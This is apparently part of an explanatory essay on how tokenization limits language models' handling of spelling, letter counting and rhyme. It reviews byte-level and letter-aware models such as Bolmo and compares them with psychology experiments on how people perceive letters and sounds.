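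The best way to measure how much tokenization still hurts a model's rhyming would be to train two models on the same text, one with tokens and one with single letters, and compare their rhymes. Spanish would be a cleaner test than English because its spelling follows pronunciation closely. If the letter model rhymed much better in Spanish, tokenization would be the likely cause of the difference.

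## Models retrained to read letters or bytes

If tokens cause a model's trouble with letters, a model trained on letters should not have that trouble. Several groups have tested this, mostly on spelling and letter-manipulation tasks rather than rhyme. Some keep the tokenizer and give the model extra information about the letters in each token. Others replace tokens with bytes, either by converting a finished model or by training a new one. Hayase and colleagues' program for sampling text one byte at a time doesn't test the idea, because its underlying model still receives tokens.

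### How a small model learns the letters in its tokens

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, compare the letters in a word to commonsense facts that people rarely write down. Any reader can see that "berry" has two r's, so almost nobody mentions it. The researchers express this with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X; C) = E[ log ( p(x, c) / (p(x) · p(c)) ) ]

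*X* is the text around a word, *C* is the word's spelling, and *E* is an average over many cases. If the surrounding text gives no information about the spelling, p(x, c) equals p(x) · p(c) and the result is zero. Cosma and colleagues argue that the result is close to zero for a model trained only on tokens.

Ordinary text contains some information about spelling. A sentence about jam, for example, makes the word "strawberry" more likely, and therefore its spelling too. Ordinary text contains little evidence that connects a token's number with its letters, but the amount can't be negligible, since GPT-J learned enough from such text for probes to detect most letters in its embeddings.

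To study how a model learns letters, the researchers built an artificial language with almost nothing else to learn. Its vocabulary consists of single characters and between 256 and 32,768 random strings, all four, six or eight letters long. A sentence is 16 of these strings in random order. The model receives a sentence and a special token for one of 19 tasks, none of which is counting. Seven tasks involve whole words, such as deleting every second word. The other twelve involve letters, such as deleting every r, which would turn "Strawberries are red and sweet" into "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet".

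A word with a letter removed is no longer in the vocabulary, so the model has to write it in single letters. The correct answers therefore gradually show which letters each token contains.

The basic model had 10 million parameters and trained only on these tasks. Its accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. Larger vocabularies and longer tokens delayed the rise. Word tasks were much easier to learn, and vocabulary size affected performance on them less.

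The researchers then added a small network of about one million parameters that reads each token's letters and their positions. At every layer of the main model, a token can attend to its own letters and to those of earlier tokens. The model still receives and writes whole tokens, so the number of tokens does not increase. The table shows how many training steps passed before models began to succeed at the letter tasks, with four letters per token.

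| Vocabulary | Parameters of the main model | Tokens only | Tokens and letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | More than 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | More than 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

With the smaller vocabulary, access to letters helped about as much as making the model 15 times larger. Cosma and colleagues say that this access also makes learning time independent of vocabulary size. The table only partly supports this, because doubling the vocabulary delayed learning in two of the three models with access to letters.

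They explain the sudden improvement with percolation theory, which describes how scattered points become one connected network as links between them accumulate. The points are tokens and letters, and each link is a fact such as "this token contains a k". The model learns these facts one by one, and once enough of them connect, it can apply them to the whole vocabulary. According to the theory, the number of steps should grow with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the steps by about 1.41. For the two larger models without letters, the multipliers in the table are 1.44 and 1.36.

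If the square-root rule held at larger sizes, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would need only about five times as many steps as one of 8,192. Learning is harder on real text, though, because some tokens are far more common than others. In experiments with Wikipedia sentences and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the basic model never learned the letter tasks, but access to letters helped considerably.

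The model that failed was tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that their remedy needs testing at a larger scale. LLaMA3-8B learned to spell 94% of the tokens in Hiraoka and Inui's test without such a remedy. Cosma's experiments show that tokens make letters slow to learn, but a large enough model trained on enough text can evidently overcome much of that delay.

### Cutting tokens at random

Developers can also keep the model's design unchanged and vary the tokens it trains on. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting tokens at random. A model that usually receives "berry" as one token might sometimes receive it as "ber" and "ry". It can learn that the pieces and the whole mean the same thing, and the shorter pieces reveal more about the spelling.

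Kaushal and Mahowald thought models already learn letters from variation in how words are split, and random splitting deliberately increases that variation. In their experiment, a little extra variation helped and a lot hurt, so the amount probably matters.

Sims and colleagues expect a better grasp of what is inside tokens to help with letter counting, and also with numbers of several digits, spelling mistakes, abbreviations, rhyme and wordplay. These don't all need the same knowledge. Random splitting could show a model that "bead" and "head" end in the same letters, but not that they don't rhyme.

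### Adding the spelling to each embedding

Rabe and colleagues make a smaller change to the model than Cosma's group. They keep the tokenizer and the rest of the network, and alter only the row of numbers that the model looks up for each token:

new embedding = ½ · [ e(t) + (1/α) · Σ R(bᵢ, i) ]

The term e(t) is the ordinary embedding of token *t*. The sum runs over the token's first 16 bytes. Each possible byte has its own embedding, and *R* rotates it by an amount that depends on the byte's position *i*, so that "on" and "no" get different results. The constant α keeps the two parts at about the same size. In the paper's largest model, the byte embeddings add 256 rows of 1,536 numbers, less than 0.05% of its parameters.

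The researchers trained models with and without these "spelling bee embeddings" on the same text in the same order. They then tested the largest pair with three solved examples before each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6 | 27.4 |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3 | 16.2 |
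| Write a word backwards | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When asked about "strawberry", the ordinary model answered two, while the model with the spelling in every embedding answered three. But the second model still miscounted letters almost three times in four. Mistral 7B, which uses ordinary tokens, scored 71.7% on the letter-counting questions in *CharBench*. The two tests use different words and prompts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that model size and training matter more for counting letters than including the spelling in the embeddings.

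On the reversal task, both models wrote the word forwards. The model with spelling had the letters and their positions, but its training probably included little practice at reversing anything. Rabe and colleagues conclude that the task requires the ability to carry out a procedure, which better embeddings don't provide.

The same embeddings slightly improved general performance, raising scores on 16 of 19 standard benchmarks, though several of these scores were close to chance. Prediction of unseen text is a better measure, and on it the improvement was equivalent to about 8% of the training computation. The advantage did not shrink in a smaller model trained on ten times as much text.

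A control experiment casts doubt on reading this result as evidence that tokens hold models back in everything they do. When the researchers gave every token the spelling of another, randomly chosen token, the model still predicted text better than the ordinary one. The prediction error was 2.912 with ordinary embeddings, 2.901 with the wrong spellings and 2.897 with the right ones, so about three quarters of the improvement came from something other than correct spelling. Leaving out the order of the letters also made almost no difference (2.899).

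This agrees with Itzhak and Levy's finding that a head start in spelling gave a model no lasting advantage at predicting text.

### Grouping bytes into larger units

Most recent byte-level models process bytes in groups, which reduces the computation that longer sequences require. In these hierarchical models, a small network combines neighbouring bytes into one list of numbers per group. A much larger network then processes the groups, and another small network turns its results back into bytes. The groups are often about as long as words or parts of words, so most of the computation is done on units much like ordinary tokens.

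The designs differ in how they choose the groups. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni and colleagues published in 2025, uses a separate small model to estimate how hard each byte is to predict, and starts a new group where the difficulty rises. The model in *From Bytes to Ideas* groups bytes into words, then words into pairs, then into groups of up to four. At the deeper levels it predicts the next few words instead of the next byte.

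Minixhofer and colleagues compared three earlier byte-level models of roughly 7 billion parameters with Olmo 3, an ordinary subword model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They tested the models on CUTE, which includes tasks such as spelling words and inserting, deleting or swapping letters. Olmo 3 scored highest at 56.9%, followed by TFree-Hat at 54.2%, the Byte Latent Transformer at 52.3%, and EvaByte, which replaces tokens with bytes without grouping them, at 50.8%.

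If the main obstacle were that tokens hide letters, the three byte models should have easily outperformed Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that models learn about letters mostly through larger size and more training, and that Olmo 3 probably trained on much more text. A byte model may need less training to reach the same level, but these three had too little to surpass Olmo 3. The comparison can't separate the effect of bytes from that of training, because the four models come from different developers and trained on different data.

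### Turning Olmo 3 into a byte model

Minixhofer's group avoided this problem by converting Olmo 3 itself into Bolmo, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. *Nature* published the work in October 2026 as *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news item from LMU Munich, one of the universities involved.

Bolmo processes text in the following steps.

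1. It looks up an embedding for each byte and adds the embedding of the longest Olmo 3 token that ends there. At the y of "strawberry", that token might be "berry".
2. A small recurrent network reads these embeddings in order, so that the numbers for each byte also reflect the bytes before it.
3. A boundary predictor decides where each group ends, and the numbers at the group's last byte stand for the whole group.
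4. The original Olmo 3 transformer processes the groups. Most of the computation happens here.
5. Bolmo adds each group's result to the numbers for the individual bytes, and a second small recurrent network predicts the next byte.

The boundary predictor compares each byte with the one after it:

score = ½ · (1 − cos(aₜ, bₜ₊₁))

Here aₜ is a list of numbers that the model calculates from the current byte, and bₜ₊₁ is a list it calculates from the next byte. Their cos is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1, and a group ends wherever the score exceeds a threshold.

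Looking one byte ahead matters because tokenizers also use the text that follows to decide where a token ends. In "Hello Wor!", a tokenizer would end a token after the r, but in "Hello World!" it would not. "Hello Wor" alone isn't enough to determine which case applies, but one more byte, either the exclamation mark or the l, usually is. When Bolmo generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the model predicts each byte together with whether a group ends after it. That gives it 512 possible outputs, two for each of the 256 bytes.

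The conversion has two stages. In the first, the researchers freeze the Olmo 3 transformer and train only the new parts to imitate what they replace. The boundary predictor learns to put boundaries where Olmo 3's tokenizer put them, and soon does so more than 99% of the time. The first small network learns to represent each group with numbers that have the same effect on the transformer's first four layers as the old token embedding. The second network learns to give the bytes of a token, taken together, the same probability that Olmo 3 gave the token.

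The first stage uses text equivalent to 9.8 billion tokens. In the second stage, the researchers train the whole model on another 39.3 billion to teach it to use the bytes. They estimate that this takes less than 1% of the training needed for a typical run from scratch.

Bolmo runs almost as fast as the subword model it came from. Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) reports about 125 bytes per second for Bolmo and about 150 for the subword model.

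A further experiment shows that the center of Bolmo also remains close to Olmo 3. The researchers took a version of Olmo 3 that Ai2 had trained further to follow instructions, subtracted the original's transformer parameters from that version's, and added the difference to Bolmo's. Without any more training, Bolmo's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the instruction-trained Olmo 3. Parameter changes made for tokens would probably not work so well in a network that handled text very differently, so the largest part of Bolmo seems to use much the same units as before, even though the model receives letters.

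### How much came from practice

Bolmo scored 78.6% on CUTE, almost 22 percentage points more than Olmo 3. But the conversion changed the training data as well as the input. The researchers added about 75 million tokens of CUTE-style exercises, only 0.04% of the data. The exercises covered 150,000 English words, none of which appear in the CUTE test.

The researchers also continued training the subword Olmo 3 on the same data to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CUTE and its multilingual version, EXECUTE.

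| Model | Input | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Subwords | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 3 with further training | Subwords | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| Bolmo | Bytes | 78.6 | 71.6 |

On CUTE, the further training accounts for 16.0 of the 21.7 points that separate Bolmo from Olmo 3, and the switch to bytes accounts for the other 5.7. On EXECUTE, the further training accounts for 14.1 points and the switch to bytes for 2.4. The exercises were all in English, so the improvement in other languages means the models learned more than the answers for particular words.

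Having letters in the input still helped, as the byte model did better on both tests with the same practice. Minixhofer and colleagues report that their byte-level models did not learn about the letters in words without this practice during such a short training run, though they think longer training or more varied data might have the same effect as the practice.

A model can receive letters and still fail to learn about them. Receiving s, t, r, a and w one after another lets a model recognize "straw", but predicting ordinary text seldom requires it to list those letters again, reverse them or remove one. A model learns to do these things only if doing so helps it predict its training text.

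Valentin Hofmann of LMU Munich, the last author of the *Nature* paper, says in the university's news item that traditional models struggle with tasks such as spelling a word backwards and that the converted models are substantively better. Bolmo is substantively better than the original Olmo 3, but only modestly better than an Olmo 3 given the same extra training.

Bolmo averaged 48.9% on two mathematics tests, below Olmo 3's 55.3%. The control, a subword model with further training, also fell, to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from the extra training and not from the conversion to bytes. On code, Bolmo averaged 40.7%, slightly above Olmo 3's 39.5%.

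### Byte models trained from scratch

Bolmo inherits a transformer that was trained almost entirely on tokens, which may limit what it can do with letters. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, avoided this by training small models from scratch. Subword models score almost 100% on some EXECUTE tasks in Amharic, perhaps because their tokenizers typically have no merges for its script and leave it as single bytes throughout the network. This gave Edman and Fraser reason to suspect that grouping bytes, as well as the tokenizer, limits what models can do with letters.

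The researchers trained their larger models, which have 24 layers and about 400 million parameters, on 4 billion words of ordinary English. In some of these models every layer processes every byte, while in the hierarchical ones many layers process only one position per word, with spaces marking the words. The researchers then trained copies of each model further, either on CUTE tasks alone or on a mixture of ordinary text and 1% CUTE tasks, with 500 examples of each task. The table gives their CUTE scores in percent and their training speed relative to the pure byte model.

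| 24-layer model | Only CUTE tasks | 1% CUTE tasks | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers on bytes | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.00 |
| 18 word-level layers, spread among the byte layers | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.04 |
| 18 word-level layers after a single byte layer | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.04 |
| Subwords | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.21 |

When trained only on these tasks, the byte models did about twice as well as the subword model. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that the form of the input matters. Every model had the same 500 examples per task, but the subword model would also have had to learn the spelling of thousands of tokens to apply what it learned to new words, while the byte models only had to learn the procedures.

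When CUTE tasks made up 1% of the mixture, the pure byte model still scored highest, but its score fell by more than 40 points. It spelled out only 73.3% of words correctly and swapped letters correctly only 25.3% of the time. Every letter was in its input and available to every layer, so tokenization can't explain these errors. The larger models all had the same problem, and only the amount of training on these tasks had changed.

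The model with 18 word-level layers after a single byte layer is arranged most like Bolmo and the Byte Latent Transformer. With the 1% mixture, it scored 17.8%, about half the subword model's score. Spreading the same number of word-level layers among the byte layers raised the score to 44.3% without slowing the model. Both models read the same bytes, so the difference must come from how the network processes them.

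### The units inside the network

Edman and Fraser looked for the cause in smaller models, with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. In each layer, they could set attention and the feedforward part each to work on bytes or on words. The four models below all receive bytes, and their first and last layers work entirely on bytes. They differ only in the ten middle layers.

| Attention in the middle layers | Feedforward part in the middle layers | Only CUTE tasks (%) | 1% CUTE tasks (%) |
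|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | Bytes | 94.0 | 31.2 |
| Bytes | Words | 64.0 | 23.9 |
| Words | Bytes | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Words | Words | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With word-level middle layers, the model scored 0.0% on CUTE even after training on nothing else. Restoring byte-level attention while leaving the feedforward parts at the word level raised its score to 64.0%. Restoring only the feedforward parts to the byte level barely helped. A subword model of the same size scored 35.5%, so a model that takes letters as input but computes mostly on words can do worse than one that never receives letters.

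This is plausible given the tasks. To swap the first and last letters of "berry", a model has to write y where b would normally come, and later b where y would come. With byte-level attention, the model can look up each letter directly as it writes. If attention in the middle layers works only on words, those layers have a single list of numbers for "berry". The early byte layer has to store all five letters and their order in that list, and the last layer has to extract the right letter from it. A subword model has much the same difficulty with a token's embedding.

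So a model can lose access to letters in two places. A tokenizer removes them from the input, and a network that groups its input can make them hard to reach in later layers. The pure byte model and the ones with word-level layers have identical input, so only the units that most of their layers compute over can explain the difference in their scores. Putting letters into the input is therefore a less complete remedy than the interface view suggests, because the model also has to keep working with them.

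The drop to zero probably overstates the effect for larger models. A 24-layer model with 18 word-level layers in the middle scored 91.6% after practicing only CUTE tasks, so a bigger network can learn to encode letters in word-sized units and recover them. It did poorly mainly with the 1% mixture, where it scored 26.4%. When Edman and Fraser gave six of its 18 word-level layers byte-level attention, the score rose to 38.5%. The same change raised the score of the model most like Bolmo from 17.8% to 40.4%, but it did not help when most of the byte layers came first or when byte and word layers alternated. Byte-level attention seems to help most where a network would otherwise have little of it near the right layers.

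Edman and Fraser point out that nearly all their 24-layer byte models scored above 90% after training only on CUTE tasks, compared with 78.6% for Bolmo, even though Bolmo had far more training. The comparison is unfair to Bolmo because it was trained as a general language model, and CUTE-style exercises made up only 0.04% of its data. The scores also cover slightly different questions, because Edman and Fraser left out two of CUTE's tasks for lack of training examples.

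These results come from small models and English text, and languages with shorter words and more characters, such as Chinese, may behave differently. For the same amount of text, the 12-layer subword model averaged 42.4% on three tests of general ability, and the pure byte model averaged 41.2%. At 24 layers, however, the subword model trained 3.2 times as fast as the pure byte model and ran 3.6 times as fast.

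That overhead gives developers a reason to compute on larger units even after they remove the tokenizer. Training Bolmo to form longer groups of bytes can make it faster, and Minixhofer and colleagues estimate that it becomes faster than Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per group. Edman and Fraser instead recommend placing byte layers at regular intervals throughout the network. Their alternating models train up to twice as fast as the pure byte model, use less than half its memory and keep most of its skill with letters.

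### Text as pictures

Researchers have also done without character codes. They render text as an image and cut it into small patches, which the model receives in place of tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues list several examples, including *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust et al., 2023).

Pictures of text preserve similarities that are lost in token numbers, such as those between "Strawberry" and "strawberry" or between a word and its misspelling. But each patch has fixed edges and, depending on its size, may contain part of a letter, a whole letter or several, so the model has to learn which shapes are letters and where each one ends. Neither Minixhofer's comparison nor Edman and Fraser's includes a model that reads pictures, so their results don't show whether pictures would make letters easier to use than bytes do.

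## How human readers compare

A person looking at a page can see every letter but doesn't necessarily read one letter at a time. Psychologists have long studied which units readers and listeners use and how easily they can identify the smaller parts within them. The perception view needs this human baseline because a language model's behavior is unhuman only if people don't share it.

### Letters inside words

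In an experiment published in 1969, Gerald Reicher briefly showed people four-letter words, single letters and meaningless strings of four letters. A masking pattern then replaced the text, and people had to say which of two letters they had seen. Someone shown WORD, for example, might have to say whether the last letter was a D or a K. The other three letters don't give the answer away, because WORK is also a word. People did about 8% better when the letter was part of a word than when it was alone or in a meaningless string. They didn't know beforehand which letter they would be asked about, so they must have recognized each of a word's four letters more reliably than one letter on its own. Psychologists call this the word superiority effect.

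Wheeler (1970), in *Processes in Word Recognition*, tried to explain away the finding that people identify a letter more accurately in a word than alone. He collected 48 sets of five words, such as READ, HEAD, ROAD, REND and REAL, in which changing any one letter of the first word gives one of the others. His 36 participants, mostly college students, picked the correct letter 76.1% of the time when it was in a word and 66.1% of the time when it was alone. All but four did better on words.

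With two options, guessing gives 50%, so the difference is larger than it looks. If people either identify a letter or guess at random, then

share identified = 2 × share correct − 1

On this simplified assumption, they identified about 52% of the letters in words and 32% of the single letters.

| Possible explanation | Wheeler's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two options interfere more with a single letter | Show the options one or two seconds later | Words still 8 points ahead |
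| The eye has to find a single letter first | Always show it in the same place | Words still ahead |
| People focus on the letters that distinguish similar words | Test all four letters of a word | Words still ahead |
| People guess the more common word | Use both words of each pair | Words still ahead |
| Words are more familiar than letters | Look at A and I, which are also words | 79.3% in longer words, 65.6% alone |

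Wheeler concluded that the letters in a word make one another easier to identify, so people don't recognize a word by identifying each letter independently. Mezrich later found a 6.1% advantage for words under similar conditions.

People were slower with words, however, averaging 1,228 milliseconds for correct answers, compared with 1,119 for single letters. Wheeler suggested that after recognizing a word, people have to scan it for the letter in question. He advised caution about the response times because his instructions had stressed accuracy and hadn't mentioned that he was recording them. If he was right about the scanning, people also take an extra step to get from a word to one of its letters.

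### Letters that readers miss

Readers can also miss letters in familiar words. When people read a passage and circle every instance of one letter, they find a t harder to spot in "the" than in "rather" (Greenberg, Koriat and Vellutino, 1998). Alice Healy studied this missing-letter effect in 1976 and attributed it to how common the word "the" is. On her account, readers process letters, words and phrases in parallel, and they recognize a familiar word as a whole before they finish processing its letters. This closely resembles tokenization, because byte-pair encoding also turns frequent strings into single units.

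Later experiments showed that frequency isn't the whole explanation. Koriat and Greenberg (1991) describe studies in which readers still missed many letters in "the" when a passage's words were in random order, but fewer than in normal text. They missed far fewer when the next word was a verb than when it was a noun, as it would be in an ordinary sentence. Healy and a colleague took this as a sign that readers also treat some groups of words, such as "on the", as units.

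Hebrew allows a cleaner test because it writes some function words as a single letter attached to the front of another word. Koriat, Greenberg and Goldshmid (1991) compared words with such a prefix to about equally common words without one. Readers missed the prefix letter more often, but not the other letters. Some Hebrew spellings can be read either as a prefix and a word or as one longer word, and readers missed more letters when they read them as having a prefix. This is like giving a model the same string split into different tokens, since only the way the reader divided the letters changed.

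Koriat and colleagues concluded that readers identify the function word, then lose it as they move on to the meaning of the sentence. Healy (1994) still maintained in *Letter detection* that the task reveals the units people read in, but accepted that sound, meaning and grammar also affect the results.

The missing-letter effect and the word superiority effect are compatible because the tasks differ. Wheeler's participants saw a single word and were then asked about one of its letters, whereas people circling letters were also reading a passage. Familiarity with a word can help people identify its letters when that is their only task, but it can also make them overlook letters when they are following the text.

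### Syllables and single sounds

The same question about units comes up in speech. The word "cat" is one syllable made of three speech sounds, or phonemes. In 1970 Harris Savin and Thomas Bever reported that people hearing a list of syllables respond faster when listening for a particular syllable than for one of its phonemes. The result seemed to show that listeners perceive whole syllables first and extract the phonemes afterwards. Several other teams replicated the result, and one found that people detect whole words even faster.

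Norris and Cutler (1988), in *The relative accessibility of phonemes and syllables*, found a flaw in the lists. If the target is "pid" and nothing else on the list starts with p, a listener can respond as soon as she hears a p, so the syllable task requires no more listening than the phoneme task. Norris and Cutler therefore added near misses. For example, listeners waiting for the syllable "fad" heard "fattening" and had to ignore it. Five groups of 24 people heard the same recordings with different targets.

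| Target | Near misses | Average response time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme | None | 470 |
| Phoneme | Words starting with a similar sound | 519 |
| Syllable | None | 494 |
| Syllable | Different first sound | 518 |
| Syllable | Different last sound | 610 |

When listeners had to analyze the whole target, they detected phonemes 91 milliseconds faster than syllables. In the slowest condition, the researchers replaced 18 people who had responded to too many near misses, evidently without waiting for the end of the syllable. Norris and Cutler call the earlier advantage for syllables an artifact of the lists.

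Savin and Bever's result is therefore poor evidence that people hear speech in unbroken chunks. The units people hear may also depend on their language. French listeners detect "ba" faster in "balance" and "bal" faster in "balcon", which matches the French syllables of these words. English listeners show very little of this effect, even with the same French recordings.

### Learning to take syllables apart

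Hearing a phoneme is a different skill from being able to remove or add one. In *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?* (1979), Morais, Cary and colleagues tested 30 adults in a poor farming area of Portugal who couldn't read and 30 from similar backgrounds who had learned to read at 15 or older. Half of each group had to remove the first sound from what the experimenter said, and the other half had to add one. Removing the p from "purso", for example, gives "urso", the Portuguese word for bear.

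After 15 practice trials with corrections, each person did ten trials with real words and ten with made-up ones, such as turning "osa" into "posa". The made-up words are the better test, because people can sometimes find a real word by thinking of one that sounds similar. On the made-up words, the illiterate adults were right 19% of the time and the late readers 72%. Half of the illiterate adults got none right.

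A follow-up with 12 other illiterate adults suggests that the instructions weren't the problem. They correctly reversed two syllables 48% of the time, but two single sounds only 9% of the time. Morais, Bertelson and colleagues (1986) found the same large difference between new groups of illiterate adults and late readers. Rhyme seems to depend less on literacy. Bertelson, De Gelder and colleagues (1989) report that illiterate adults in Brazil had some success at judging rhymes and removing a vowel from the start of a word.

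These experiments couldn't show whether reading in general mattered or only reading an alphabet. Read, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave a similar test to workers at a university in Beijing (*The ability to manipulate speech sounds depends on knowing alphabetic writing*, 1986). A Chinese character represents a whole syllable with a meaning, not individual sounds. Since 1958, schools have also taught pinyin, a way of writing Chinese in Roman letters, but most older people had never learned it.

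| Group | People | Made-up words correct (%) | Real words correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, unable to read | 30 | 19 | 36 |
| Portugal, learned to read late | 30 | 72 | 89 |
| Beijing, Chinese characters only | 18 | 21 | 37 |
| Beijing, characters and pinyin | 12 | 83 | 93 |

People who could read only characters did about as badly as people who couldn't read at all. The two Beijing groups also differed in average age (49 and 33) and schooling (seven and ten years), which might explain part of the gap. But the best scorer among those who supposedly knew only characters had learned a little pinyin from her son, and at least two people who could barely read pinyin any more still got 17 of 20 answers right. People can also learn the skill without an alphabet. One person who didn't know one got one made-up word right on her first attempt, then all ten on her second attempt, which used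 a different sound.

Morais, Cary and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of deliberate access to phonemes. The illiterate adults may well have divided speech into phonemes unconsciously. Someone can hear that "cat" and "bat" differ without knowing that each consists of three sounds and that only the first is different. In a later review, Morais suggests that detection times, too, reflect how people become aware of sounds, not the order in which they process them. That would limit what Norris and Cutler, and Savin and Bever, can conclude from the times they measured.

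Probing has revealed a comparable gap in small language models, where a letter count can be decoded from the early layers even when the model's answer is wrong. The comparison is only about access to information, since probing can't detect awareness.

### Rhyming without hearing

People who are born deaf, like a model trained on text, have to learn about the sound of words without hearing them. In *Rhyme generation by deaf adults* (1989), Vicki Hanson and Nancy McGarr asked deaf college students to write rhymes for a list of about 50 words. Roughly half of the answers rhymed. Of these, 30% had an ending spelled differently from that of the original word, such as "through" for "blue", so the students couldn't have found them by copying the ending.

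The wrong answers show that the students also relied on spelling and lipreading. LaSasso, Crain and Leybaert, in *Rhyme Generation in Deaf Students*, give examples from the 1989 study, including "dear" for "bear", which is spelled similarly, and "want" for "one", which looks similar on a speaker's lips.

That study had no hearing participants, so in 2003 LaSasso and colleagues compared three groups of ten students. The first group was hearing. The second was deaf and had grown up with cued speech, in which the speaker adds hand signals to distinguish sounds that look alike on the lips, such as p, b and m. The third was deaf and had not grown up with cued speech, and most of its members had grown up with sign language or learned it later. Some test words had endings that are always pronounced the same way, such as "-ail", while others had endings like "-ear", which sounds different in "bear"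 and "rear". The table gives the percentage of answers that rhymed.

| Group | Endings with one pronunciation | Endings with several | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Deaf, with cued speech | 95.4 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Deaf, without cued speech | 85.6 | 75.6 | 82.0 |

The deaf students did worse on endings with several pronunciations, as one would expect if they partly relied on spelling. The overall difference between the hearing and cued-speech groups was not statistically significant, but a comparison with ten people per group can detect only fairly large differences.

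Hanson had already found signs that deaf people use sound when they read silently. In experiments published in 1987, deaf and hearing students had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. Both groups responded faster to pairs such as "wave" and "save" than to unrelated pairs. They were no faster with "have" and "cave", which look just as similar but don't rhyme. When the nonwords were unpronounceable, similar spelling alone also sped up responses, but rhyming pairs sped them up more.

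Not all deaf readers use sound this way. In *Reading Achievement in Relation to Phonological Coding and Awareness in Deaf Readers*, Mayberry, del Giudice and Lieberman reviewed 57 studies with 2,078 participants, and only half found significant evidence that deaf readers use sound. Allen and colleagues (2009) estimate that using sound accounts for about 10% of the variation in deaf readers' achievement. *Avoiding Unintended Consequences*, a critique of American policies on teaching reading, argues that deaf people can read effectively without using the sounds of speech.

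Skilled human readers can also be weak at rhyme, so that weakness alone doesn't make a language model's handling of text unhuman. Such readers can also learn much about sound from indirect evidence, as Llama did from text. But the deaf students had sources that a text-only model lacks, including lip movements and their own speech. They could also see how words are spelled. Matching word endings is a good shortcut for rhymes like "sail" and "mail", but tokenization made it hard for GPT-3 to use.

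### Looking at letters and recalling them

These experiments rule out the simplest form of the perception view, in which people work with letters and models work with chunks. A word's familiarity affects how people see its letters, and people may need years of schooling before they can separate a spoken syllable into its sounds. Like models, people can therefore use a unit fluently while having trouble with its parts.

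The important difference is that a person can go back to the letters. A reader who misses the t in "the" can look again and find it, and Wheeler had to hide the word after an instant to prevent this. A subword model can attend to the token for "strawberry" repeatedly, but it will only get what training has stored about that token.

As the commenter who defended the interface view in the discussion of Long's essay argued, a person who hears a word is in a position more like the model's than a reader is. She has to recall the spelling, and writing it down may help her count the letters. She can still learn more from hearing the word than a model can from a token number, because the sounds suggest many of the letters. But the sounds can also mislead her. "Strawberry" has only two r sounds, so someone who counted by ear would give the same wrong answer as the models, though there is no evidence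 that the models make the mistake for this reason.

| | Person reading a word | Person hearing a word | Subword model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in the input | Yes | No, but the sounds suggest many of them | No |
| Checking the spelling | Look again | Recall it or write it down | Recall it or write it out |
| Copying a made-up word | Letter by letter | By repeating the sounds | From its tokens, if training covered them well enough |

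The effect of training is also only partly comparable. The late readers in Portugal learned to remove a sound from words they had never heard before, because the sound was always present in the spoken word. In this respect, they resemble byte-level models more than subword models, which must also learn how their tokens are spelled. In Edman and Fraser's tests, a pure byte model did about twice as well on CUTE as a subword model with the same practice.

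The scores of people and models are harder to compare. Wheeler adjusted how long each person saw the words so that about 75% of the answers would be right. His 76.1% therefore doesn't measure how well people can read letters without a time limit, and it can't be compared with the models' scores in *CharBench*. PhonologyBench gave people and models the same rhyme task, and people did better than every model, but only two people took it.

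The kinds of errors are more informative than the totals. People identified letters more easily inside a familiar word, while GPT-4o had more trouble locating letters in longer tokens, which tend to be common strings. This may be because people could see the letters and the model had to recall them. The difference could also come from the tasks, since people identified letters while GPT-4o gave their positions, and Wheeler tested only four-letter words.

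### Strings that people can repeat

People differ from language models most clearly on glitch tokens. ChatGPT couldn't reproduce " SolidGoldMagikarp" and wrote "distribute" instead, but someone who has never seen the word can copy it from the page or repeat it after hearing it. Even people who can't take a word apart can usually repeat it. When the illiterate adults in Portugal failed to remove the m from the made-up word "mosa", a common mistake was to say "mosa" again, and the Beijing workers often repeated the experimenter's syllable too.

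Milder glitches have a human counterpart. In Portugal, 46% of the illiterate adults' errors on made-up words and 32% of the late readers' errors were real words. For example, several people said "amigo" (friend) when asked to remove the m from "migó". ChatGPT similarly repeated "bsite" as "website". In both cases, a familiar word replaced an unfamiliar string that resembled it. "Distribute" doesn't resemble "SolidGoldMagikarp" in spelling, sound or meaning, and none of these experiments found people substituting such an unrelated word.

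The effect of a leading space also has no obvious human equivalent. A word's surroundings and appearance do affect how people read it. They miss more letters in "the" before a noun than before a verb, and Healy found that they detect letters differently depending on how familiar the word's shape is and where it lies in their field of vision. Context can mislead a model in a somewhat similar way, as when Claude misjudged the length of a line containing "@@". But adding or removing a space can also give a model entirely different token numbers. When someone left the space out of "The Nitrome", text-davinci-003 wrote about curry. A person reading "TheNitrome" may hesitate but can still see all ten letters and where the space belongs.

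## Whether this is an artifact or a different kind of perception

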